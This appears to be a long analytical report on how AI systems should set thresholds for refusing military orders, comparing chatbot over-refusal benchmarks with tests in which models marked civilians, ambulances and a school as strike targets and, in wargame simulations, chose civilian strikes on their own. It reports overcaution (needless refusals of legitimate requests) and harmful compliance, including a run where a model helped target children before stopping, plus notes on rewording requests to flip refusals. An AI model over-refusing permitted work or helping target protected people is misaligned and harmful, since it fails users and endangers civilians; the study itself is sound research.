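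A slow answer raises the penalty for asking. If delay raises it from 0.2 to 0.5, the range for asking shrinks to between 5% and 50%. The human then reviews 78 orders instead of 171, and the system obeys six unlawful orders without asking, up from three. If the target will be gone before any answer can arrive, asking has the same effect as refusing and also wastes an officer's time. Before it asks, the system should therefore estimate how long an answer will take. Volume can also cause delay, since 171 reviews at ten minutes each would take one officer more than 28 hours.

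An officer who approves everything is worse than no officer. In the last row of the table, 19 of the 20 unlawful orders go ahead, and the officer has also done 171 pointless reviews. This could easily happen in practice, because only about one in eleven of the orders the officer sees is unlawful, so approving is nearly always right. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from December 2025, warns of automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

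If the officer never blocks a lawful order but misses some unlawful ones, asking is better than never asking as long as the officer catches at least two-thirds of the unlawful orders the system sends. A military could measure the officer's catch rate by mixing invented unlawful orders into the queue, provided that approving one cannot trigger a real strike.

### When the estimates are wrong

All of these calculations assume that the system's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the orders it rates at 10% really are unlawful. If it instead understated the odds of unlawfulness threefold, an order it rated at 9% would really have a 23% chance of being unlawful. With an R of 10 and nobody to ask, it would refuse 9 lawful orders and obey 13 unlawful ones, instead of 36 and 8. Crews would probably welcome the change, because they would notice only the drop in wrongful refusals.

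Chow's rule is vulnerable to this error. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, and cites work showing that his rule does badly when the estimates are far off. In *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), the best rule for declining to decide depends on the gap between the estimated and true probabilities. Such a rule would help with a system that is confident and wrong, which would otherwise never ask a human. But nobody knows the true probability for a single order, so developers would have to estimate the gap from past cases with known answers.

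The system only needs to place the probability that an order is unlawful below 2%, above 80% or in between, so confusing 30% with 60% does no harm while the link to a human works. The 2% boundary is harder to check than the 80% one. Among 500 orders rated at 2%, about 10 should turn out to be unlawful if the ratings are accurate, but chance could easily produce any number from 4 to 17. Testers would need thousands of cases to tell a true rate of 2% from one of 3%.

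A language model's yes-or-no answers are a poor substitute for a probability. The models that Dong and colleagues tested could often tell whether using a household tool would improve a situation, but a large improvement didn't make them say yes more reliably than a small one. Most were open models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so stronger systems may do better. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that a model can tell a 3% risk from a 15% one just because it can answer "Is this strike lawful?"

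Commanders would also like to know before a mission which orders a system will refuse. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested four language models with 300 basic requests on ten sensitive topics, and used d' and the criterion to measure how well the models predicted their own refusals. A military could test its own systems the same way, comparing each prediction with what the system then did.

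Calibration can also fail after testing, when conditions change. The Belfer Center describes how models can respond inappropriately to real-world data that differs statistically from their training data. Suppose smoke or unfamiliar clothing makes unlawful strikes harder to recognise, so that their average score falls from 2 to 1 while the scores of lawful orders stay the same. At the old criterion, the system would still refuse 36 lawful orders but would obey 16 unlawful ones instead of 8. Total refusals would fall only from 47 to 40, so someone monitoring the refusal rate might not notice. To detect the change, the military would have to keep testing the system on new cases with known answers, taken from where it is operating.

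Drones in a fleet can also make the same error together. Suppose ten drones receive the same unlawful order, and each has a 42% chance of obeying it, as in the second row of the first table. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten would obey would be about 1 in 6,000. But ten copies of the same software with the same information will usually make the same mistake, so the chance is close to 42%. Tests on single drones wouldn't reveal the difference, because the average error rate is the same in both cases. Human units have some protection against shared errors, because one soldier may object when the others don't. Wrongful refusals can cluster too, and if every drone guarding a base refuses at once, nothing is left to defend it. Testers should look for errors that occur together, and a commander might want at least one check that runs on different software and different sensors.

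The base rate may be the hardest number to get right. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) argue that nobody can set a threshold properly without information about base rates, and no armed force has a reliable count of its unlawful orders. Test cases can also introduce a wrong base rate. If developers calibrate the system on cases that are half lawful and half unlawful, it will treat unlawful orders as 49 times more common, relative to lawful ones, than they are in the example. A 9% threshold would then stop 549 of the 980 lawful orders. Developers can correct for this if they know the real base rate or a plausible range for it.

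The base rate also depends on who is in command. Under a commander who ignored the law, perhaps 100 of every 1,000 orders, or 10%, would be unlawful. A system with its threshold still set for 2% would obey 42 of those 100. With the threshold set for 10%, it would obey only 15, but it would refuse 155 lawful orders instead of 33. The main sign of such a commander would be a rise in refusals at the old setting, from about 5% of orders to 9%. A faulty sensor could cause the same rise, so people outside that commander's unit should examine the refused orders before anyone loosens the threshold.

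## What chatbot over-refusal shows

Armed forces have little experience of adjusting a machine's refusals, but chatbot companies have been doing it in public for years. Chatbots sometimes refuse harmless or legitimate requests. This is called over-refusal, the civilian counterpart of wrongful refusal, and researchers have measured it in dozens of models. The best models now distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones much better than those of 2023 did. But when a developer adjusts a model to refuse fewer harmless requests, it still often complies with more harmful ones, and vice versa.

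### How training produces refusals

Before safety training, a language model will attempt almost any request, including one for bomb-making instructions. Developers first fine-tune it on example requests with ideal answers, some of which are refusals. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), describes an older method in which the reward for a risky request depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

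Such training can produce a cruder rule than the developers intended. If the examples include 1,000 harmful requests containing the word "kill" and only 10 harmless ones, a model that refuses whenever the word appears will be right about 99% of them. But it will also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call this lexical overfitting and consider it the likely cause of over-refusal. They couldn't confirm it for the models they tested because the developers hadn't published their training data.

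Over-refusal can also be deliberate. A developer who considers harmful compliance much worse than needless refusal accepts some needless refusals to prevent it. Lexical overfitting has no such justification, because it makes the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with 25 in each of ten categories, such as figures of speech and video games. Röttger and colleagues lightly edited these to produce 200 harmful counterparts, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". They read and classified every answer themselves. The table counts only outright refusals, and the values of d' are calculated from their figures.

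| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2, with its original system prompt** | 38% | 99.5% | 2.9 |
| **Llama 2, without it** | 14% | 97.5% | 3.0 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 0.8% | 23.5% | 1.7 |
| **Mistral 7B, with a safety prompt** | 9.6% | 87.5% | 2.5 |
| **GPT-4** | 6.4% | 97.5% | 3.5 |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 wouldn't explain how to kill an opponent in the video game *Call of Duty*. Removing the prompt cut its refusals of harmless requests by almost two-thirds, but its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (d') hardly changed, so the removal mostly raised its threshold for refusing. GPT-4 discriminated better than Llama 2 without the prompt, refusing as many harmful requests but fewer than half as many harmless ones.

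The safety prompt apparently also improved Mistral's ability to tell harmful requests from safe ones, whereas Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mostly move the refusal threshold. Mistral deliberately released this model without moderation, so the prompt may have led it to use distinctions it could already make. The first Mistral figure is also rough, since it depends on two refusals among 250 prompts.

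XSTest soon became too easy for newer models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of harder prompts. A lightly restricted model wrote harmful requests, then rewrote them as harmless ones that still sounded alarming. Three other models voted on which rewrites were safe. Cui and colleagues added 600 harmful prompts to the resulting 80,000 harmless ones and tested 32 models.

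Models that refused a larger share of harmful prompts usually also refused a larger share of harmless ones. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. Cui and colleagues calculated it on a subset of about 1,000 hard prompts, chosen because at least three leading models had refused them. Refusal rates on that subset, such as 91% for Claude 3 Opus, are therefore much higher than ordinary users would have seen.

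A correlation this strong would be expected if the models had similar discriminability but different thresholds. Another of their experiments shows the same pattern within a single model. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 62% of the harmful prompts and 13% of the hard harmless ones. A system prompt telling it to be helpful and safe raised the first rate by about 35 percentage points and the second by about 55. These rates give a d' of about 1.4 with and without the system prompt, so the prompt moved only the threshold.

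### Has the trade-off eased?

Two years later, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation between the two errors across 21 models that anyone can download. Qwen 2.5 7B made both errors less than 1% of the time. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of harmful ones.

Every model may still face the trade-off. If models differ widely in discriminability, the weak ones make more errors of both kinds, which can hide the trade-off in a comparison across models. The result does show that a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety. None of the 21 models is among today's strongest.

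Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested more recent models on biology. Their 141 prompts come in sets of three, which pose similar protein-design tasks about a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a protein from a tightly controlled organism or toxin. A separate set of 15 prompts openly asks for help making something more harmful. These are some of the refusal rates from May 2026:

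| Model | Harmless protein | Tightly controlled organism or toxin | Openly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.20** | 3% | 82% | 100% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview** | 4% | 17% | 96% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 58% | 88% | 100% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| **Kimi K2.6** | 92% | 95% | 100% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

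Whether a model should refuse the prompts in the middle column is debatable, because they describe legitimate research. In the outer columns, Grok and Gemini made few errors of either kind, whereas Kimi refused the harmful requests but also nearly everything else.

Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, refusals of harmless prompts more than doubled, while both versions refused every prompt in the other two columns. This looks like a lower refusal threshold, but because those two scores were already at their maximum, the test couldn't have detected an improvement on subtler requests. Weidener and colleagues caution that they measured each company's whole service, including any filters around the model.

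Companies' own tests usually give much lower over-refusal rates, because most of the prompts are easier. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports that Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for Opus 4, which is within the margin of error. Acceptable responses to harmful requests rose from 97.3% to 98.8%, so the newer model handled harmful requests better without clearly refusing more harmless ones.

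Later releases more often reduced one error but increased the other. *Section 8*, part of an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model refused 0.06% of harmless requests, down from 0.71% for Opus 4.6, but that its share of acceptable responses to harmful requests fell from 99.3% to 97.8%. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. On cybersecurity coding tasks, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused harmless ones more often. Opus 5 may be an exception, since Anthropic reported good results on both errors.

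A low average over-refusal rate can also hide a high rate in a particular field. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Fable 5 on requests about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists frequent refusals of harmless science questions among users' complaints about the model.

Other recent papers also report a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,235 harmful requests about national security and public safety with harmless ones that used similar keywords, and reported the trade-off among models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares ways of training models that reason step by step. One method, R2D,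 made models refuse most harmful requests, but it often made them refuse many more harmless ones too. Another, SafeChain, reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave little protection against harmful ones.

The trade-off has eased for clear cases, where the best models now make few errors of either kind. In harder cases, developers often still choose which error to accept.

### Training on look-alike pairs

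Developers can counter lexical overfitting by training on harmful requests alongside harmless ones that closely resemble them. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested this on two models trained to refuse certain political requests. Adding verified harmless counterparts cut wrongful refusals near the boundary by 48 percentage points in one model and 53 in the other. Correct refusals fell by only 3 and 4 points.

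This was almost certainly better discrimination. With the bell curves used earlier for 1,000 orders, a threshold change alone could produce such a lopsided result only if the models had started by catching more than 99.9% of the requests they were meant to refuse. Other versions in the same paper caught 83% and 56%. But scores on XSTest and on general harmfulness hardly changed, so pairs for one kind of request apparently did little for others.

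### Grading the answer

Yuan and colleagues show how judging a request by its apparent intent can fail. OpenAI's o3 model gave full specifications for a circuit to ignite a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like an engineering problem. It refused when asked for the same information more bluntly.

In August 2025 OpenAI described "safe completions", a method it had used to train GPT-5 that grades the model's answers. Each answer gets one score from 0 to 1 for how well it complies with the company's policy and another for how helpful it is, and the reward is the product of the two. A full answer to a risky question might score 0.2 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.18. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. Training would favour general advice without the dangerous details, which might score 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6.

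To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, safe completions made responses to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Outside reviewers compared the two versions' answers about illicit behaviour and rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%.

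The automated helpfulness scores are less convincing, because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice a higher one. A model could improve its score on malicious requests just by refusing more informatively. *ALTSTEER* (2026) explicitly aims for this kind of improvement, leaving the refusal boundary in place and making the refusals more constructive.

Safe completions mainly add a third option between full compliance and refusal, rather than moving the threshold or improving discrimination. They also seem to make the remaining errors less serious. Among unsafe answers to biology questions, 15% of GPT-5's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 43% of o3's, though the two models differ in many other ways.

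### Writing down the cost of refusing

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, counts unhelpfulness as a drawback. This gives wrongful refusals more weight relative to wrongful compliance, and so moves the threshold towards compliance. It would make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones only if it also led the model to examine the context of a request more carefully.

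The evidence from later models is mixed. Opus 4.7, released after the constitution, refused more harmless biology prompts than Opus 4.5, released before it. Sonnet 5 scored better than Sonnet 4.6 on Anthropic's measure of adherence to the constitution but refused more harmless cybersecurity requests. Other changes could explain both results, and a written principle has no effect on a separate filter that blocks requests before they reach the model. A principle that says over-refusal is harmful, but not how harmful, also leaves whoever designs the training rewards to decide how much weight to give that harm.

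### What carries over to military systems

Röttger and colleagues think it reasonable to tolerate some over-refusal, because it "does not obviously cause harm itself". That is usually true of a chatbot, but not of a drone protecting a convoy. A military that copied a chatbot's threshold would be copying a tradeoff chosen for refusals that do much less harm. For software that works in many steps, the harm from a wrongful refusal falls somewhere between these two cases. Weidener and colleagues note that one refusal can stop an entire automated research project. If a targeting assistant needed 20 steps and wrongly refused 1% of them at random, about 18% of its jobs would stop.

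Chatbot users can also reword a refused request and try again. If each rewording had an even chance of succeeding, two further attempts would reduce wrongful refusals from 10% of harmless requests to 2.5%, and correct refusals from 90% of harmful requests to 22.5%. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that most benchmarks test each prompt separately. It measures whether rewording a request without changing its meaning flips the model's decision. A military should run the same test on lawful and unlawful orders, since a crew can reword either, though only while it has radio contact with the drone.

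Wording is a useful warning sign for a chatbot, because most people who ask how to kill someone shouldn't get an answer. But lawful and unlawful orders to fire often use the same words, so look-alike pairs are the most promising method to borrow. Two training cases might be identical except that in one the enemy soldiers have surrendered. Since the benefits in *Safety for Whom?* were so local, developers would probably need pairs for each legal rule. Written pairs also wouldn't help a drone whose camera can't show whether anyone has surrendered.

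How harmful a model's answers are can also depend on the language of the request. Lee and colleagues found that models generally gave less harmful answers to harmful requests in Korean than in English, although part of the difference came from the tricks used to get around the models' safeguards. A coalition would have to test its system in every language its commanders use.

Companies decide what counts as a harmful request. When OpenAI introduced safe completions, it also changed the test in its policy on illicit behaviour from whether a user wanted instructions to whether the answer would materially help someone do harm. A change like that can immediately turn a correct refusal into a wrongful one. A military can't rewrite the law of armed conflict in the same way, and its lawyers will disagree about some of the test cases. Even with chatbots, Al Hasan and Biswas found that two automated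 judges agreed closely about over-refusal but much less about which answers were harmful. An armed force should therefore expect its figure for wrongful compliance to be less certain than its figure for wrongful refusal.

Safe completions transfer easily to a decision aid, which could describe a doubtful target and list what still needs checking without recommending a strike. They are harder to apply to a weapon, because a missile strike has no harmless partial version. A commander could approve fallback actions in advance, such as following the ammunition truck or sending back pictures. The drone should choose only from those actions, because a drone trained to be as helpful as the law allows might otherwise substitute an attack that nobody ordered.

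## How current models err on military requests

Published tests of language models on military tasks report refusal rates from zero to 98%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the testers asked and what they counted as a refusal. A commander should not treat any of these figures as the expected error rate of a system in service.

### Questions chosen to provoke refusals

EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells language models for military use, reported the highest refusal rates. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) asked 31 public models 221 questions that US Army veterans had written without help from AI. The veterans aimed for questions that soldiers ask fairly often but that a model would probably refuse.

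Software searched each response for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a second language model classified the response as a refusal on safety grounds, a deflection (a vague or evasive reply) or a statement that the tested model lacked the information. Here are some of the results. The rows don't add up to 100% where models returned blank responses or lacked the information.

| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused |
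|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek R1** | 66.7% | 6.2% | 25.8% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off** | 58.1% | 0.3% | 41.6% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 42.4% | 3.0% | 54.6% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 39.2% | 12.8% | 45.1% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on** | 16.6% | 0.2% | 83.3% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 4.2% | 0.6% | 95.2% |
| **Nova 2 Lite** | 1.8% | 0% | 98.2% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.3% |

With 221 questions, a rate near 40% is uncertain by about 6.5 percentage points either way, so the small gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 could be due to chance. The gap between DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.2 is far too wide for chance to explain.

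But soldiers would see lower refusal rates in ordinary use, because the veterans picked questions that models were likely to refuse. If such questions made up 5% of everything soldiers asked, and GPT-5.2 answered all the rest, it would refuse slightly less than 5% of the total.

It is also unclear how many of the refusals were wrong. A question about terrorist tactics might come from a sergeant or from a terrorist, and a public model usually can't distinguish the two. Refusing might be sensible on a public website but a serious failure on a secure network that has already checked the user's identity. Some of the refusals FitzGerald and colleagues measured may therefore be due to the lack of an authorization check.

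The scoring looks fairly reliable. Three judge models agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time. However, they could all make the same mistakes, and the researchers left a full comparison with human labels for later. An evasive reply that contained none of the listed phrases would apparently count as an answer.

EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in showing that public models refuse too much, but it also reported that one of its own military models refused 96.7% of the questions. A bigger problem is that the study recommends "zero refusals" for closed military models. The veterans' questions were all meant to be legitimate, so a model that refused none of them might still comply with requests it should refuse. The study also found that developers could train or edit away most refusals, which makes a low refusal rate poor evidence of good judgment.

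### Questions from the rulebook

*ARMOR 2025*, which researchers at Virginia Tech presented in May 2026, found almost no refusals. They tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations. Most models refused none of the questions, and Qwen 3 Next 80B, which refused most often, declined only nine (1.7%).

Even 1.7% may be too high, because the researchers counted any response other than A, B or C as a refusal. A model that rambled or got the format wrong would look as if it had refused. The paper is also slightly inconsistent, since it counts seven refusals by DeepSeek R1 but spreads them over nine categories of question.

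The questions mostly test knowledge of the rules. In one, a strike would probably kill 15 civilians and the model must identify what limits the attack. The correct answer restates the rules on proportionality and precautions. Models got between 81% and 95% of the questions right on average. They did worse on questions that required weighing competing considerations than on those that required picking out a stated fact.

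A model that chooses the right answer might still obey an order that breaks the rule, just as people can pass an exam on the law of war and still commit war crimes. A wrong answer doesn't count as wrongful compliance either, because nobody asked the model to carry anything out.

### Why the results differ so much

The two studies tested some of the same models, so the choice of models alone can't explain why their results differ. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions and none of the doctrine questions. DeepSeek R1 was the most willing public model in the EdgeRunner study but had the second-highest refusal rate in *ARMOR 2025*.

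The main reason is that the researchers selected their questions in opposite ways. EdgeRunner's veterans looked for questions that would trigger refusals. The Virginia Tech team reviewed its questions by hand to avoid violent content, so that keywords wouldn't set off safety filters. Multiple-choice questions also require much less of the model. Picking the correct statement of the proportionality rule doesn't give anyone a new way to hurt people, but a free-form answer about explosives might.

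Refusal rates can change a lot even between similar sets of questions. FitzGerald and colleagues had language models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions. Command R+ refused 81% of the originals and 30% of the variations. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same questions, and a ranking based on a single set may be unreliable.

### Marking targets from the air

The evaluation company Vals AI tested models on something closer to the work of an armed drone. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published on 17 November, covers 14 models and three kinds of task:

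- In the drone test, models marked targets in footage from a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. Soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists and ambulances appeared in almost 200 camera views, most of them computer-generated.
- In the survey test, models reported whether they could see people. After each positive report, the researchers showed the model the same place after a strike.
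- In the satellite test, models marked military targets in real images of Minab, where the school stands beside a military compound.

In the drone test, Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79% of its responses to plain requests, Claude Opus 5.5 in 71% and GPT-6 Astra in only 6%, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. These figures don't show how often the models endangered civilians, because a response that marked only a tank counts the same as one that marked an ambulance. However, models did often mark civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers.

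The figures don't show how often models refused, either. CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models mostly refused or returned an empty list. An empty list might be a quiet refusal, or the model might have found nothing. A commander would need to know which, because they could mistake an empty list from a scene full of tanks for an all-clear.

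In the survey test, most models carried on after seeing casualties, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused after several steps. In one run, Opus 5.5 helped identify four adults and two small children for simulated strikes before it wrote that it was "troubled that I didn't stop sooner". A tester who recorded only how the run ended would count this as a correct refusal, although all six people had already been hit. Multi-step tests should record whether and when a model refuses.

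Refusals in the Vals tests were also fragile, and often disappeared when the researchers presented the task differently.

### The Minab images

NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials under plain requests. Models from companies other than Anthropic marked it at most about half as often, and three OpenAI models never marked it.

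With only 32 trials, the true rate for Opus 5.5 on these images could be anywhere from about 51% to 82%, and the rate for an OpenAI model could be as high as 9%. More trials would narrow those ranges but would not show how the models perform on other schools. A score of zero also does not prove that OpenAI's models recognised the school, because a model that marks nothing gets the same score.

The images dated from 2024 and 2025 and showed the wall between the school and the compound, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. The researchers counted the school as marked if a box covered it or a point fell inside its outline. A box drawn carelessly around the whole site would therefore count as marking the school, although a weapon aimed using that box might still hit the school.

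The test doesn't show that any of these models contributed to the real strike. But it gives reason to doubt that recent photographs would prevent another one, because Opus 5.5 had them and still usually marked the school as a target.

### Different versions, different thresholds

Claude has become much more likely to mark targets. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its responses to satellite images, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%.

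Vals AI links the change in Claude to Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which dropped an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the newer one may just be better at reading satellite images. A fair test would compare two versions of one model trained on different constitutions, and only Anthropic could easily run it.

If Opus 4.5 marked anything in only 6% of responses, it marked the school in at most 6%, which looks much safer, but it also left the military compound unmarked in at least 94%. A much lower refusal threshold would produce the same pattern, so these figures don't show that the older model was any better at telling a school from a barracks.

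The companies mostly replied that nobody should be using their public models this way. Anthropic said the requests were "very clearly" against its rules, that the test measured image recognition rather than performance in real operations, and that it had begun work on new safeguards before the report came out. It also told TechCrunch that the results were not acceptable. OpenAI said it was developing safeguards against misuse involving drones. Google said its models weren't intended for this use. The Pentagon said it doesn't comment on external reports.

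By these companies' rules, a public model should refuse to pick targets even when only a tank is in view. An armed force that had bought a targeting aid would call that refusal wrongful. Vals AI, which worries especially about armed groups and other non-state users, therefore treats willingness as a failure, while EdgeRunner treats it as the goal. Both positions make sense for the users each has in mind. They mostly disagree about who is giving the order, and neither test told the models this in a form they could verify. Vals AI also had no access to the versions that companies adapt for government customers, so nobody outside those companies can say how those versions would have scored.

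### When the model chooses the target

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested what models do without orders. In each simulation, a single model played all six nations in a fictional air war. For 14 turns, each nation could take up to three actions from a menu of 30. These included strikes on five military targets, five civilian targets (such as a hospital and a refugee camp), and five targets with both military and civilian uses (such as a bridge).

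Each model played 30 simulations. Llama 3.1 struck at least one civilian target in 67% of them, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in 17%. These percentages are high partly because each simulation offered up to 252 choices. Llama averaged 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation, or about 1.4% of those choices, and Gemini averaged 0.9, or about 0.4%. Even the lower rate would be intolerable in an actual war, because no one may lawfully attack these targets while they remain civilian.

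For strikes on civilian and mixed-use targets, expected civilian deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test that gives a model only one order would miss this increase.

Drinkall acknowledges that the menu of actions may have encouraged aggression, because half of them were military strikes or other uses of force. All three models are also old. The main problem for anyone setting a refusal threshold is that the models weren't obeying or refusing anyone's orders. The study measures unlawful actions that the models chose themselves. This matters for software that proposes targets by itself, but it can't be used to calculate how often a model would wrongly obey an order.

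### Half of each measurement is missing

Estimating d' requires a system's refusal rates for both lawful and unlawful orders. The two sets of orders should also be closely matched, so that the system can't tell them apart by topic or vocabulary. None of these studies provides both.

| Study | Refusal of lawful requests | Compliance with unlawful orders |
|---|---|---|
| **FitzGerald and colleagues** | Measured, on questions likely to provoke refusal | Not measured |
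| ***ARMOR 2025*** | Measured, on questions about rules | Not measured |
| **Vals AI** | Unclear, because marking nothing may not be a refusal | Partly measured, through marks on protected people and buildings |
| **Drinkall** | Not measured | Not measured, because nobody gave orders |

Drinkall also describes a 2025 study by Mavi and colleagues that gave models unlawful targeting orders and recorded whether they refused. The study provides the figure missing from the first two rows, but it included no matching lawful orders, so a model that refused every order would score best.

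Combining refusal rates from different studies doesn't give a reliable d'. For example, if GPT-5 Mini refused 97% of unlawful orders, using its 94.7% refusal rate on the veterans' questions would give a d' of about 0.3, barely better than guessing. Using its zero refusals in *ARMOR 2025* instead would give a d' of about 5, higher than any model's in the tests of civilian requests.

The satellite test comes closest to a matched comparison, because the school and the compound appear in the same picture. If, over the same set of trials, Opus 5.5 marked something in 92% and the school in 69%, it can't have marked any one military building in more than 92%. Its d' for telling that building from the school would then be at most about 0.9. This is a rough limit for one site, and it concerns buildings rather than orders, but it is well below the 2 or 3 that models achieve on written civilian requests.

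### A test of both errors

A better test would use look-alike pairs of orders, as in training. The two orders would differ in one legally decisive fact, such as whether the enemy soldiers have surrendered. Each would carry a valid code and come from an officer entitled to give it, so that any refusal would reflect the system's assessment of the order's legality. The system would receive each order in a fresh session, without the other order in the pair. For a drone, the decisive fact would have to appear in the video, not the text.

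Three military lawyers would independently label every order, and only pairs on which all three agreed would count towards the error rates. The testers would record whether the system obeyed, refused or asked a human, how long it took, and how likely it judged the order to be unlawful. They could then use those probabilities to work out how the errors would change at other thresholds without rerunning the test.

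The number of pairs needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. Suppose the system's d' is 2 and it wrongly refuses 3.6% of lawful orders, as in the earlier example with a cost ratio of 10. The first two columns of results show the 95% margin of error. The last column shows the highest rate of wrongful compliance that is still plausible if the system refuses every unlawful order in the test.

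| Pairs of orders | Margin for d' | Margin for the wrongful refusal rate | Wrongful compliance still possible after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | ±0.5 | ±3.7 points | 3% |
| **500** | ±0.23 | ±1.6 points | 0.6% |
| **1,000** | ±0.17 | ±1.2 points | 0.3% |

A reasonable design would have 1,000 pairs, with 100 for each of ten legal rules, such as those protecting medics, prisoners and schools. That would measure overall d' quite precisely and show whether the system was badly wrong about any one rule. The pairs would have to describe different situations, because a thousand rewordings of ten scenes would give much less information than the table assumes. Testers should also keep the pairs secret, so that developers can't train on them.

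At five minutes an order, three lawyers could each label all 2,000 orders in about 21 working days. Collecting realistic video would probably be harder, since computer-generated scenes may contain clues that real ones don't.

Even this test would leave out the people who use the system. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) objects that model tests reveal little about hierarchical organisations under time pressure, where staff may rely too heavily on the software. The armed force could meet part of that objection by giving the same orders to two groups of officers under time pressure, one with the system's advice and one without it. If the officers with the system approved more unlawful strikes, a good d' for the software would offer little reassurance.

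## Thresholds for defensive, offensive and nuclear missions

The right refusal threshold depends on the mission. Under the break-even rule, a system refuses when the chance that an order is unlawful exceeds 1/(1 + R), but the ratio R depends on how many people each error would kill and whether anyone can try again. Missions also differ in how rare real targets are and whether there is time to ask a human. In most of the cases below, the doubt was about facts, such as whether a radar contact was a fighter or an airliner. The same rule applies to these cases, using the chance that the target is harmless instead of the chance that the order is unlawful.

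### Two ships in the Persian Gulf

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet and radioed it, but never fired. Iraq, which was not fighting the United States, called the attack a mistake. The Navy's inquiry found that the rules of engagement allowed the captain to defend his ship without waiting to be hit, and that the crew had not readied the ship's defences in time, including an automatic anti-missile gun.

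On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's combat system recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that the plane was descending towards the ship, and linked it to a code used by F-14 fighters. The Navy's investigators thought stress had made the crew unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

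The first disaster probably influenced the second. After the attack on the Stark, the Navy revised its rules in the Gulf to stress that captains need not take the first hit, and the Stark's captain lost his command. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the captain of USS Sides, another American warship nearby, worked under the same rules and judged that the airliner was no threat.

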